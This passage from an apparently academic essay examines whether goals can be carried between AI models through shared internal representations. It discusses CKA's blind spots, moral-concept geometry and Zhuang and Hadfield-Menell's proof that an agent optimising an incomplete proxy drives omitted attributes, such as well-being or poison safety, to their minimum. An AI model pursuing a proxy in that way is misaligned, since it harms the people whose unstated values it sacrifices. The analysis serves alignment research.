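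The same method worked less well with image classifiers trained without text. Adding a translated word direction made the right class about 20 times as likely relative to the others, but on a logarithmic scale the effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own direction. For translation from classifiers to language models, the figure was 20%. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The right class gained more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. A goal that depends on telling dogs from wolves would therefore have been at risk even with hundreds of known pairs.

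These experiments all relied on pairs, so they support the fourth premise but not its combination with the third. They also show only that a direction has some effect in another model, which is much less than transferring a goal would require. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about a study by Agarwal, who moved concept directions between five models in all 20 source-target combinations. Translated directions had an effect in 71.0% of cases and the models' own directions in 68.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This success rate counts whether an effect occurs but does not measure its size.

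### Moral concepts in models and people

Truthfulness and sentiment are simple compared with most of what people value. Several studies have examined moral concepts using Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on a few separate concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Yu and colleagues give the most favourable evidence. They studied 14 language models from four families and used short written scenarios to compute a direction for each of five concerns. They then checked whether these directions picked out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concern. In the seven models not yet trained to follow instructions, the directions succeeded for all five. This structure therefore seems to come from ordinary text, which different models largely share. However, the threshold for success was low, since a labelled post only had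 to score higher than a comparison post more than 55% of the time, when chance is 50%.

The models diverged when they were later trained to follow instructions. This training strengthened the representation of care in one Llama model but weakened the representations of all five concerns in one Qwen model. Two models that start with similar moral concepts could therefore end up with less similar ones, depending on who trains them.

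Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. They compared 23 models with human judgments of 16,135 everyday actions. For each concern, they subtracted the overall average from a model's vectors, then separately averaged the vectors for the most typical good actions and the most typical bad ones. If the model represents good and bad as opposites, the cosine between the two averages should be negative.

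| Opposed categories | Average cosine | Models with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Yu and colleagues tested whether a model can tell that a post is about care and not, say, loyalty, while Li and colleagues tested whether it separates care from harm. A utility function needs both distinctions, but the second is more important because confusing care with harm would reverse the goal.

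But a positive cosine between care and harm doesn't prove that a model confuses them. The two occur in similar contexts, such as hospitals and families, so their average vectors may be close even if some other direction separates them. Li and colleagues looked for such directions by training linear probes to predict the human judgments. The best probe for care and harm explained 34% of the variation. Each judgment came from a single person, so some of the unexplained variation is probably disagreement between people.

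The models also only partly reflected how typical an action is of its category (killing is a more typical harm than slapping). The correlation with human judgments averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55.

A model can also learn to give human-like answers without arranging its concepts as humans do. When Li and colleagues trained four models to prefer the human moral judgments, the models' accuracy rose to between 69% and 78%, but the similarity between their internal arrangement and the human one hardly changed. This partly helps the defender, because a model with weak geometric agreement may still have the concept. But a method that matches concepts by their geometry could fail to find it.

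Models may also agree with each other more than they agree with people. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found similar relations among six moral directions in three models, although all three came from one laboratory and learned from comparable text. Moral psychology predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The models showed no evidence of this grouping, and their most consistent pairing, care with sanctity, takes one value from each group. The test could not have reached statistical significance with only six directions, so the human grouping may still be present. If it is absent, a goal could transfer easily between these models and still poorly translate what people meant.

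Even within one model, moral judgments can depend on the language of the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found no "universal moral anchor" and found that the moral values expressed in a scenario affected a model's verdict differently in different languages. A defender of the argument could answer that the model has the same concepts in every language but weighs them differently. If so, the concepts might translate, but we would still have to decide which weights to carry over.

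### Agreement on average and agreement on one goal

High similarity between two models doesn't necessarily make these worries less serious, because a similarity score is an average and may not describe a single case such as a utility function. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) makes this precise for CKA using linear readouts, which predict a quantity from a model's vectors by taking a weighted sum of the entries.

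Choose a target z that gives each item a number, such as how poisonous each mushroom is. Fit the best readout of z in model X and the best one in model Y, with a penalty for large weights. Then multiply the two predictions for each item and add up the products. The total is proportional to

zᵀ K_X K_Y z,

where K_X and K_Y are the tables of inner products from which CKA is computed. If we average this over random targets, whose values are uncorrelated from item to item and have equal variance, and then normalise it, the result is exactly linear CKA. A high CKA therefore means that the two models' readouts agree on average over all these targets. It doesn't mean that they agree on toxicity.

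Here is a case where they don't. Suppose model X describes mushrooms along ten independent directions. Nine of them, such as size and colour, have a variance of 1, and toxicity has a variance of 0.1. Model Y has the same nine directions but does not represent toxicity at all. CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so

CKA = √( 9 / (9 + 0.1²) ) ≈ 0.9994.

A goal of serving safe mushrooms is easy to express in X and impossible in Y, yet the CKA score is almost perfect. Even if toxicity had the same variance as the other directions, CKA would be 0.95. With 100 equal directions instead of ten, losing one would leave it at 0.995. Some other scores weight all directions equally, whatever their variance, but they would also drop only slightly if one direction in a hundred were lost.

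Measures of translation accuracy have the same weakness. Ramidi and Scharp call vec2vec highly effective because its translated vectors reached a cosine of about 0.92 with the correct ones. At that cosine, about 15% of a translated vector's squared length is perpendicular to the correct vector. In the mushroom example, toxicity accounts for only 1.1% of the variance, so a translation could lose toxicity entirely and typically still have a cosine above 0.99.

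One reply is that important distinctions are unlikely to have so little variance, because people write a great deal about what matters to them. This is plausible for poison and other familiar dangers, but less so for distinctions that matter in only a few situations, and Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models mostly share the directions with the most variance. Sadeghi and Becker's maps were also less accurate on texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so a good fit on ordinary text may not extend to a particular concept.

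Harvey and colleagues also define a worst-case score, which uses the target on which the two models' readouts agree least. That score is too strict to be useful here. It can never be above zero, even for identical models, because a target that gives every item the same number always scores zero. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing models on fixed targets that matter in a given context. For a utility function, this means checking the translated goal itself on items whose value we know, including rare items that matter a great deal.

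### What an agent does with an incomplete goal

Even if a translation loses only toxicity, the agent may fail to do most of what we want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how this can happen, using a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent receives a proxy, a goal that includes only some of the attributes.

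Their first theorem states that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The table shows one possible course, with starting values chosen for illustration and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

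| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true utility rises and then falls below its starting value. A short trial would therefore make the incomplete goal look successful.

The second theorem is that fully optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each level of utility, the feasible states at or above it all lie within finite bounds. Roughly, this condition means that gains in some attributes can't make up for unlimited losses in another.

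A translated goal that has lost toxicity is an incomplete proxy in this sense, but the theorems apply only if the lost attribute competes for resources. If testing mushrooms for poison takes time that the agent could spend gathering more of them, the agent will stop testing. If safety requires no resources, the agent has no reason to reduce it, and whether the meal is safe depends on chance. The theorems also assume that the agent optimises without limit, so a weaker agent might stop while the true utility is still rising.

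Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can keep gaining utility by updating the proxy at regular intervals, based on the attributes' current values. For a translated goal, this means comparing the agent's results with the original goal and correcting the translation before too much utility is lost. Someone must therefore still be able to measure toxicity without model Y, which doesn't represent it.
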